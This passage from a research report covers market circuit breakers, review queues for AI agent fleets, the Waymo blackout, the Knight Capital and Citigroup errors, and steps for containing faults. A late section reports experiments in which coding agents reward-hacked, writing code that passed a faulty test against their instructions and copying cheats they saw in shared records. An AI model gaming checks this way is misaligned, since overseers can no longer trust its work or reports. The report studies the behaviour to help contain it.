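The exchanges have also proposed the 23rd amendment to the LULD Plan, which would move nearly all exchange-traded products into the tier with the narrower 5% bands. That would stop a false price sooner but leave less room for error in the starting price.

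### China's four-day breaker

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rules. On 7 January the market closed for the day 30 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rules that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

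*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU regulator ESMA, suggests that investors rushed to sell because they feared being locked in. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which also examines effects between different classes of Chinese shares, reaches an unfavourable conclusion too. But the market was already under stress, so the breaker may not have caused all of the selling.

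The US had a similar problem on 27 October 1997, when its circuit breaker stopped trading for the first time, with the Dow down 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour, but the index kept falling, and a second halt closed the market early with the Dow down 7.2%. According to the MWCB Working Group, SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and that there was little sign of buyers running out. The industry concluded that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early close may have encouraged selling after the first halt. Exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30% the next year, but these were too high to be useful in 2010.

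### The four halts of March 2020

Today's 7% trigger first stopped the market during the Covid crash. All percentages in the table are changes from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

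The index fell further after every halt but never reached the second trigger, a 13% fall. If that trigger had been only two percentage points below the first, as in China, the same price falls would have closed the market for the day on three of the four dates. On 18 March, investors would have missed a recovery that erased nearly half of the day's largest loss.

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 stocks had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then became steadier. The group likened this steadier trading to that of January 2020, before the crash, but its detailed analysis supports the comparison mainly for exchange-traded products. Volatility in other stocks settled at about the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks.

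The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, also reached a favourable conclusion in its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, which describes a study of the same four halts. Returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after trading resumed, although Investment Executive reports that the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

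*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which used a comparison group, found that volatility and this gap both increased immediately after reopening. But trading volume also rose, and traders bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. A halt can therefore attract buyers without making the first minutes of trading calmer.

### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

The rush to sell before an expected halt is called the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares gradually over the afternoon and sees that the index is down 6%. Trading will stop if the fall reaches 7%, so the investor sells everything at once. If many others do the same, their sales push the index down to that threshold. Investors with borrowed money have a particularly strong reason to hurry, because their losses can grow while they cannot sell.

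Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory how halts can increase price swings by making people trade early. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a whole market with a circuit breaker. In their model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price nears the trigger, and large falls become more likely than large gains. The breaker also makes the price more likely to reach the trigger, as an earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains. The 2024 paper reports that market data support the model's predictions.

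Other evidence is mixed. Guillaumie and colleagues review studies of price limits on individual shares in Asia. In India, trading sped up as shares approached their lower limit but not their upper one. In Taiwan, prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one.

Brogaard and Roshak (2016) provide the best evidence against a magnet effect in US single-stock pauses. US regulators introduced these pauses for different groups of stocks at different times, so they could compare stocks that had pauses with stocks that didn't yet. They found fewer and milder extreme price moves in stocks with pauses. They attribute this to well-informed traders holding back some orders near the trigger, since a pause would stop them from using what they know.

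The Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, but its argument is weaker. It argues that 7% was not a natural stopping place because the index kept falling after the halts in March 2020. But the magnet effect concerns how prices reach the trigger, not where they go afterwards. The group also cites 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then turned back up. On the other four days when the index fell at least 6%, it went on to reach 7%. Five days are too few to settle the question, especially as the halt on 16 March came only a second after the market opened.

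The theory and the findings on single stocks may both be right. A seller loses little from a five-minute pause in one stock but can lose a lot from being unable to trade for the rest of the day, so the rush to sell should be greatest before a long halt. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which closes the market for the day, because the index has not come close to it since exchanges adopted the current rules.

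### What happened after 8,896 European pauses

The ESMA paper has one of the broadest samples of single-stock pauses. Guillaumie and colleagues counted 8,896 pauses between April and December 2016, in 3,360 stocks and ETFs across 20 trading venues. They compared trading just before and just after each pause. The table gives the average changes for stocks, in basis points. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

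| Minutes compared on each side of the pause | Change in volatility | Change in bid-ask spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.39 (not significant) | +3.44 |
| 5 | −0.36 | +1.84 |
| 10 | −1.70 | +0.79 |

After the pause, the market took several minutes to calm down, and trading cost more in the meantime. Buying and immediately selling €10,000 of shares in the first two minutes would have cost about €3.44 more than before the pause.

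These averages leave out many of the most serious cases. The researchers removed pauses in the first and last 15 minutes of the day, and any that came within ten minutes of another pause in the same stock, which left only 4,250. They studied the day after Britain's Brexit vote separately, and 658 of that day's 1,250 pauses were part of a series of closely spaced pauses in one stock. After a series ended, volatility fell by about 24 basis points and the spread narrowed by about 60. Repeated pauses may work well in a severe shock, or the worst of the shock may have passed by then.

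The study also tested whether pauses help the market find the right price. In large companies' shares, 80% of the price move before a pause typically remained ten minutes after it. For example, a 5% fall became a fall of about 4%, which suggests sellers had overreacted. The auction that ended the pause captured about 30% of the price change that the earlier trend did not predict, compared with 12% for ordinary midday auctions.

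Across all stocks, the earlier price move persisted in full on average. By the paper's own rule, the auction result is not economically meaningful in that case. The claim that pauses improve prices is therefore better supported for large companies than for stocks in general.

### The missing comparison

A simple before-and-after comparison tends to make a halt look more effective than it is. The ten minutes after the most volatile ten minutes of the month will probably be calmer whether or not the exchange stops trading. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened without the pauses.

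One solution is to compare halts with price moves that almost triggered one. Brugler and Linton did this on the London Stock Exchange, using moves that came within one percentage point of the trigger. They found that after a price fall triggered a pause, trading quality worsened in that stock, but the pause helped to stop the trouble from spreading to other stocks. This method requires knowing the trigger, which only about half of the European venues in the ESMA study publish. Similar stocks that keep trading are a poor comparison group because the pause can change how people trade them too.

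An operator of AI agents could choose the exact trigger at random each day, say between 4% and 6%, which exchanges rarely do. On days when the price fell by 5%, some fleets would have stopped and others would not, by chance, so the difference between them would be a fair estimate of the effect of halting. The operator would need many such days, or many separate groups of agents, before the estimate was reliable. Random triggers would also make it harder to rush to trade before a halt, as researchers on the magnet effect have pointed out.

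### How long to stop, and what else to stop

US exchanges shortened their first market-wide halt from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996 and 15 minutes in 2012. They justified the first cut by saying that technology had made it quicker to deal with large imbalances between buyers and sellers. Most European venues in the ESMA study paused single stocks for about four minutes on average, though Milan averaged ten minutes and sometimes extended a pause to 50. The right length depends on who has to respond. A halt in an agent fleet needs to last long enough for each agent to make at least one new decision, and longer if a person must check the news.

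How much harm a halt does depends on why people are selling. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a bank run, with each person selling for fear that others will sell first. A halt can interrupt the run, but it also traps people who need the money. In an earlier paper of the same name, Draus and Van Achter found that circuit breakers do the most good when few traders are likely to need cash urgently. That is a reason to halt agents that manage long-term savings rather than agents that are selling to fund a withdrawal.

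Halts also work better when linked markets stop together. In March 2020, the futures exchange heard about each of the four halts on a conference call and then stopped its own trading manually. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during these delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived too late.

When one market halts and another stays open, the results vary. In 2010, orders moved to other venues and prices kept falling. In Europe, Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on secondary venues nearly stopped when the main market paused, as investors waited for its new price. An operator can't count on AI agents to wait in the same way, so a halt should cover every venue where its agents can trade and every related product.

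Exchanges restart trading after a halt with an auction. Traders submit, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then carries out the matching ones at a single price that allows the most trading. Many European venues end the auction at a random moment, which makes it harder to time a last-second order. Since October 2020, US index futures have reopened five minutes before the stock market to give investors an early indication of prices.

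Some US exchanges also delayed reopening if the auction price would have fallen outside set limits. In March 2020, exchange-traded products on those exchanges were less likely to be paused again soon after reopening than products on an exchange without this safeguard. That exchange has since adopted it.

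## How much can human reviewers catch once a fleet is flagged?

Human reviewers can catch only a small share of the errors from a fleet-wide fault in its first minutes if they must check each case separately. Hundreds of cases arrive together, most wait in a queue, and reviewers miss some of the errors in the cases they do check. At Waymo, Knight Capital and Citigroup, people had plenty of warning signs but reacted too late. Review works better when one decision can cover many similar cases and software limits the damage in the meantime.

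### How fast the queue grows

Suppose 1,000 agents each raise one case within ten minutes, and a reviewer needs two minutes per case. That is 2,000 minutes of work, so clearing it in those ten minutes takes 200 reviewers:

**reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case / minutes available**

With fewer reviewers, cases arrive faster than people can clear them. The table assumes that the cases arrive at a steady 100 a minute.

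| Reviewers | Cases waiting after ten minutes | Further time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 750 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 900 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 10 | 950 | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Seven reviewers would be enough for the same 1,000 cases if the cases arrived independently over an eight-hour day. An average ten-minute period would bring 21 cases, and an unusually busy one about 35. An operator that staffs for ordinary days therefore has about a thirtieth of the reviewers it needs when a shared fault makes every agent ask for review at once. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they worry about.

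The harm also depends on what an agent does while its case is in the queue. If it stops and waits, the delay can itself cause damage. If it carries on, the review may come too late, and then

**share of errors caught in time = share of cases reviewed in time × share of errors that reviewers notice**

Fifty reviewers check a quarter of the cases in the first ten minutes. If they notice 60% of the errors in those cases, they catch 15% of all errors. Waymo's cars stopped and waited, whereas the trading systems at Knight and Citigroup kept trading.

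### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these checks as a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment and had worked well in smaller power cuts.

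The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) with the city's records from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars have no notable trouble. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
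| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, both misreported this count of stops as more than 1,500 stranded robotaxis. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In over 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to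 fetch it.

Waymo has not published how many requests it received, how long each took or how many people were answering them. Two months later, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars need remote help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

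Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. If every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, 70 people working only on these requests could have answered them all in about 100 minutes. The day's total may therefore have been manageable, and the problem was that so many requests came at once. Waymo similarly attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests.

The backlog also slowed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These callers often knew which car was blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, so the most urgent information was delayed.

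Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Waymo suspended it about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. Stopping earlier would probably have helped, but it would not have cleared the streets at once, since the city's reports peaked after the suspension.

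### What changed after the power cut

Waymo told the CPUC in January that it had added two measures. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the information it needs to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager said such cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

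Marking the region is the more important change because it replaces hundreds of separate questions with one decision. A shared fault is the worst case for reviewers who work through cases individually, but it also produces nearly identical cases, so one answer may be right for all of them. The risk is that a wrong answer then reaches every car, and remote staff do make mistakes. The senator's report cites an incident from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Operators could limit this risk by trying a group decision on a few agents first.

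Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents and now sorts operational problems by priority. At a city hearing in March, its representatives would not say how many people it had added or when its capacity would grow.

Since July, California has required someone who can see the car's situation to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rule does not limit how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request.

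The new rules also require companies to report immobilised cars and to say whether several stopped at the same time. But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Of the 1,593 stops in December, more than 96% would not have counted as immobilised. The CPUC already counts stops of two minutes or more, but companies usually claim that this data is confidential, and Waymo released the December total voluntarily. San Francisco's agencies want the number, length and location of such stops so that they can plan for the next emergency.

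In May, the CPUC asked Waymo for its procedures for major disruptions, and in August it approved the company's updated safety plan (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Staff could check only whether the plan met existing requirements, so the approval isn't evidence that the procedures would work in another power cut.

Waymo also has not published results from a second blackout of that size. In November 2026, it paused service in San Francisco again because cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Giving cars better information about blackouts does not help them handle a flood. An alert for any sudden rise in requests, whatever their subject, would cover more unexpected events.

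### Knight Capital's unread e-mails

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that a technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, which still contained an old trading function. That function had once counted completed trades so that it would stop once an order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter years earlier without retesting the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders that it had already filled. Within 45 minutes, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

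Staff had a chance to prevent all of this. From about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the order router and an error in the old function. Nobody acted on the e-mails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and the recipients did not usually read them.

Senior staff at Knight noticed the problem at the open, when a large position began to build up in an account for trades the system could not match to orders. But they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when a position exceeded it. By the end, the faulty trades had left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

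Staff then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made those servers run the old function too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, a two-minute review costs about $20 million unless trading stops first. Two simple automatic checks could have helped: one comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and one stopping new orders once the firm's total position passed a limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

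### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The Citigroup error began with a person, but the software's response to it is a good test of warnings against blocks. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and typed the amount into the box for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK markets regulator, traces what happened next:

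| Step | Type of control | Value still going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the order | None | $444 billion |
| A pop-up lists 711 messages, and the trader dismisses every one that can be dismissed | Warning | $444 billion |
| Two limits that the trader can't override reject part of the order | Block | $196 billion |
| A second pop-up shows the total, and the trader clicks "OK" | Warning | $196 billion |
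| The trading system rejects seven of the individual orders | Block | $189 billion |
| The trading system suspends 242 more while it is selling | Automatic halt | About $26 billion |

The trading system was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed and cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. That was still about 24 times the intended amount. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the sales starting, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

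Neither warning stopped the trader. The first pop-up showed only 18 of its 711 lines unless the trader scrolled down, so its design was clearly part of the problem. But the second was short and gave the correct total, about 3,400 times what the trader intended, and the trader approved that too. A shorter list might not have prevented the mistake.

The blocks and suspensions stopped about 94% of the order, but the remaining 6% disturbed markets in several countries. One reason is that the London desk had no block on the total value of a basket of shares, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London did have a limit of $2 billion on each company's shares, but the mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so a typical line passed. Limits on individual AI agents likewise do not cap the fleet's total.

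A limit can also become too loose over time. Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending live orders when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, then failed to check whether the new level still worked.

Like the pop-ups, the staff monitoring the trading did not stop the order. It was a public holiday in Britain, and eight minutes before the error, the team that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk because of planned leave. That desk received 284 alerts about the order and did not escalate any of them. A separate risk team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team e-mailed the desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. While the order was running, other staff searched the news to find out why prices were falling.

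The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK banking regulator, added £33.9 million.

### When a warning is enough

A mistaken warning does little harm because the user dismisses it and carries on, but a mistaken block stops legitimate work until someone lifts it. Warnings are therefore reasonable for unusual actions that an operator can easily undo, such as a change to a draft. They are a poor defence against a large, fast loss because they work only if someone reads and believes them in time.

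An operator can also combine the two by blocking the action until a different person approves it. On the Citigroup desk, this might have worked because a colleague would not have shared the trader's belief that the order was for $58 million. It would work less well for a fleet, because a thousand blocked actions would again create a queue, with a thousand requests waiting for that second person.

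### How often people approve what agents ask to do

The best current figures come from coding agents. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether people looked at what they approved. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, but so would a careless one who refused 7% at random and caught only 7% of the harmful requests. To distinguish careful review from careless review, an operator needs to know what share of harmful requests people approve.

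Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise differently as they gain experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may act without asking | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often when something looks wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise one agent, since a person who isn't answering constant approval requests can pay more attention to the work. It is harder to do with a fleet, because nobody can watch a thousand agents closely enough to interrupt the right one.

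### What people miss when they rely on a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, or to overlook a problem because the machine has not pointed it out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured both effects with students in a simulated flight task. Students who had only instruments responded correctly to 97% of a set of important events. Students who also had a computer aid, which usually alerted them to events but missed these, responded correctly to 59%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

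Expertise helps, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
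| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers of AI agents are in a similar position, because most requests are harmless and most alarms are false.

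None of these experiments involved people approving an agent's actions, so the percentages may differ somewhat for that task. Still, the results suggest that an operator should not assume a reviewer will catch nearly every error, even with enough time to look.

### Giving reviewers fewer cases

A review budget caps the number of cases that each person handles in an hour. It has to leave some slack. If cases arrive at random and take two minutes on average, a standard queueing formula gives the typical wait for a single reviewer:

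**average wait = minutes per case × busy share / (1 − busy share)**

When a reviewer is busy half the time, cases wait 2 minutes on average. The average wait rises to 18 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to 38 minutes at 95%. Keeping the queue short therefore requires reviewers to have a little spare time on a normal day.

The review budget also has to limit how many cases the fleet raises. Ten reviewers who each handle 20 cases an hour can review 200 an hour, so a fleet of 1,000 agents can raise an average of only one case per agent every five hours. When the agents exceed that rate, the software should slow them down or group their cases. Otherwise the reviewers will fall behind or start approving cases faster. This recommendation rests on arithmetic, as there seem to be no published trials of review budgets for agent fleets.

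Sorting cases by risk and reversibility can help far more than hiring reviewers. In the same study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as e-mailing a customer, were irreversible. Suppose 1,000 agents each take ten actions a minute. If each review takes two minutes, keeping up with all 10,000 actions would require 20,000 people. Reviewing only the irreversible ones would require 160, which is still a lot, so an operator would need hard limits to handle most of those as well.

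The sorting software can hide important cases, as Citigroup's filter did when it removed 276 of 284 alerts. An action that is reversible on its own can also be harmful when many agents take it. A stopped robotaxi can drive on a few minutes later, but an ambulance behind it will still have been delayed. The software should therefore raise the priority of a routine case when many agents submit similar ones. Waymo's sorting system may do this, but the company has not published enough detail to tell.

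### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An operator can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by adding fake harmful requests to the queue and using software to block any that reviewers approve. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. With 100 fake requests, an operator would know the catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

Planted errors may also improve performance by making harmful cases less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. They improved mainly because they were more willing to report a target, so they also raised more false alarms. These experiments used visual searches in a laboratory, and the method is still untested for approving trades or code changes.

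An operator could test the queue by submitting several hundred similar fake requests at once, rather than one at a time, and measuring how long the urgent ones wait. San Francisco's agencies have asked regulators to require joint emergency exercises with robotaxi companies, including some on the road. The Citigroup case suggests running some drills on a public holiday or just after a handover, when unfamiliar staff are on duty.

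### Letting reviewers stop the fleet

Reviewers who can only approve or reject individual cases have to catch a shared fault every time it appears. If any reviewer can stop all the agents involved, the first catch may be enough. Suppose each reviewer has a 59% chance of noticing the fault, as in the flight experiment. If their misses are independent, the chance that five reviewers all miss it is 0.41⁵, or about 1%. The real chance will be higher because reviewers see the same screens and may be misled in the same way, but the advantage over case-by-case review is still large.

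Letting any single report stop the fleet would cause too many false halts. If reviewers wrongly see a fault in 1% of normal cases, a fleet that raises 1,000 cases a day would stop about ten times a day. Requiring three similar reports within ten minutes would cut this to about once a week, if the cases are spread over an eight-hour day and the mistakes are independent. This rule would hardly delay the response to a real fault, because fifty reviewers would produce about 30 correct reports after looking at one case each.

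California now requires remote assistants for driverless cars to be able to immobilise a single car. Stopping a whole fleet in traffic could block the streets, so the fleet-wide equivalent for robotaxis would be an order to finish the current manoeuvre and park. No published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who can stop a fleet with reviewers who can't. The case for giving reviewers that power comes from the arithmetic and from incidents such as Knight's, in which senior staff could see the positions growing but the company had no procedure for halting the router.

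## How is a fault contained, and when can stopped agents resume?

An operator has contained a fault when no running agent can act on it or pass it on. Stopping the agent that made the first mistake is often not enough, because other agents may already have picked up the mistake from a shared file or message. Stopped agents can resume once the operator has found the cause, tested a fix on the recorded event and on variations of it, and run a small group of them without trouble. Even a careful restart can fail. In the summer of 2026, Waymo changed its software and returned to freeways in stages, but in November its cars drove into a closed section again.

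### Where a fault survives

Suppose a trading agent misreads an old article and concludes that a healthy company is bankrupt. It records this in a file that the whole fleet uses, tells two other agents, and starts a helper agent to sell the company's shares. The operator notices the sales and stops the first agent.

| Where the fault survives | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Orders already sent | The exchange carries them out. |
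| The helper agent | It keeps selling, because it is a separate program. |
| The shared file | An agent that starts tomorrow reads that the company is bankrupt. |
| The other two agents' memories | They repeat the claim without saying where it came from. |
| The first agent's saved memory | It reaches the same conclusion after a restart. |

Memory is the hardest of these to clean because long-running agents regularly replace their detailed records with summaries. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its own action log. After several rounds of summarizing, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent treats it as a fact.

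Some copies may be out of the operator's reach. For example, the agents that used a German wiki as a message board left their notes on somebody else's website.

### Six steps to contain it

1. Freeze actions. The software that carries out the agents' decisions refuses new actions and cancels pending ones. It should pause the agents without closing them, since closing a program can erase the working memory that investigators need.
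2. Revoke credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens that agents act with. A helper or a forgotten scheduled job may hold a copy, so the operator has to cancel the key at the service that accepts it. If a token can't be cancelled and lasts an hour, a copy may work for up to an hour. The operator also needs its own separate key, or it may lock itself out before it has cancelled the pending orders.
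3. Shut down sub-agents, the helpers that other agents have started. If an agent starts three helpers and each of those starts three more, stopping the first agent leaves twelve running. The operator can find them all only if its software records which agent started which.
4. Isolate the affected group. Every agent that may have picked up the fault loses access to shared files and messages, for both reading and writing.
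5. Preserve logs. The operator copies the agents' memories, messages and inputs to a place that no agent can change. This has to happen before anyone starts cleaning up, because the cleaning destroys evidence.
6. Restore a known good state. The operator returns files, memories and settings to a version saved before the fault began.

The last step depends on knowing when the fault began, which is usually before the alarm. Suppose the false claim entered the shared file at 11 am, the alarm went off at 2 pm, and the system saves backups at midnight and noon. The noon backup already contains the claim. Restoring the midnight backup loses 14 hours of other work, which someone has to check and put back. Restoring files also doesn't undo trades already made or e-mails already sent. The older version has to be a good one, too. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing new code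 from the servers where it was working correctly.

An operator can take all six steps only where it controls every agent, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call singular governance. If other companies' agents have read the false claim, the operator can warn those companies but can't remove it from their agents' memories. Researchers have tested parts of the sequence, especially isolation, but apparently no one has published a trial of the whole sequence on an agent fleet.

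### How far does isolation have to reach?

The best evidence on how bad behaviour spreads within a fleet comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the test anyway, which its instructions forbade.

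When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These teams produced their own records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on. Later experiments controlled what the record contained. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in about four fifths of the sample.

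| What the agents saw | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat | 96% | No accepted cheat | 44% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% | An accepted cheat without the note | 96% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest agent | 20% | An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |
| A new problem, in the same conversation as an accepted cheat | 70% | A new problem, in a conversation without one | 32% |

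The 44% in the first row is high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone was enough to start the cheating. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Blocking a bad action does little to contain it if other agents can still read it. In one experiment, most agents copied a cheat even though the record labelled it as rejected. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) went on to cheat. It is hard to judge how much of that came from seeing the cheat, because between 6% and 44% of agents cheated without seeing one, depending on the instructions. Agents probably copy a rejected cheat because it is still a working example of how to pass the test. Deleting rejected work from the shared record is the obvious remedy, but Vaid did not test it.

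Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six others. One agent in each network always cheated, and none of the code carried a label. On the first of two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

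These networks show why isolation has to be quick. In half of the designs, agents sat on a grid and saw their nearest neighbours, while in the others the connections were random. If every agent that sees a cheat copies it, the number it can reach is:

| Rounds since the first cheat | On a grid | With random connections, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 186 |

The spread is slower in practice because many agents don't copy. In Vaid's random networks, 34% of agents cheated, compared with 26% on the grids, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference. Still, an operator has more time to respond if it splits its fleet into small groups with few connections.

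The operator should choose which agents to isolate by what they have read, because an exposed agent may not have misbehaved yet. If 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat themselves, isolating every agent with such a neighbour would stop more honest agents than cheats. That is tolerable if the isolation is short and the operator quickly releases agents whose work passes a check.

Warnings can help keep the remaining agents from cheating. When agents could see one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings have to appear early and in the right place. A single warning did much less after the cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent left a note in the record above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

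The choice of model matters too. In 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and always reported the faulty test. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found roughly the opposite with other versions: Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An operator would therefore have to test the exact models it uses. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to trading or driving.

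### The contact list that never existed

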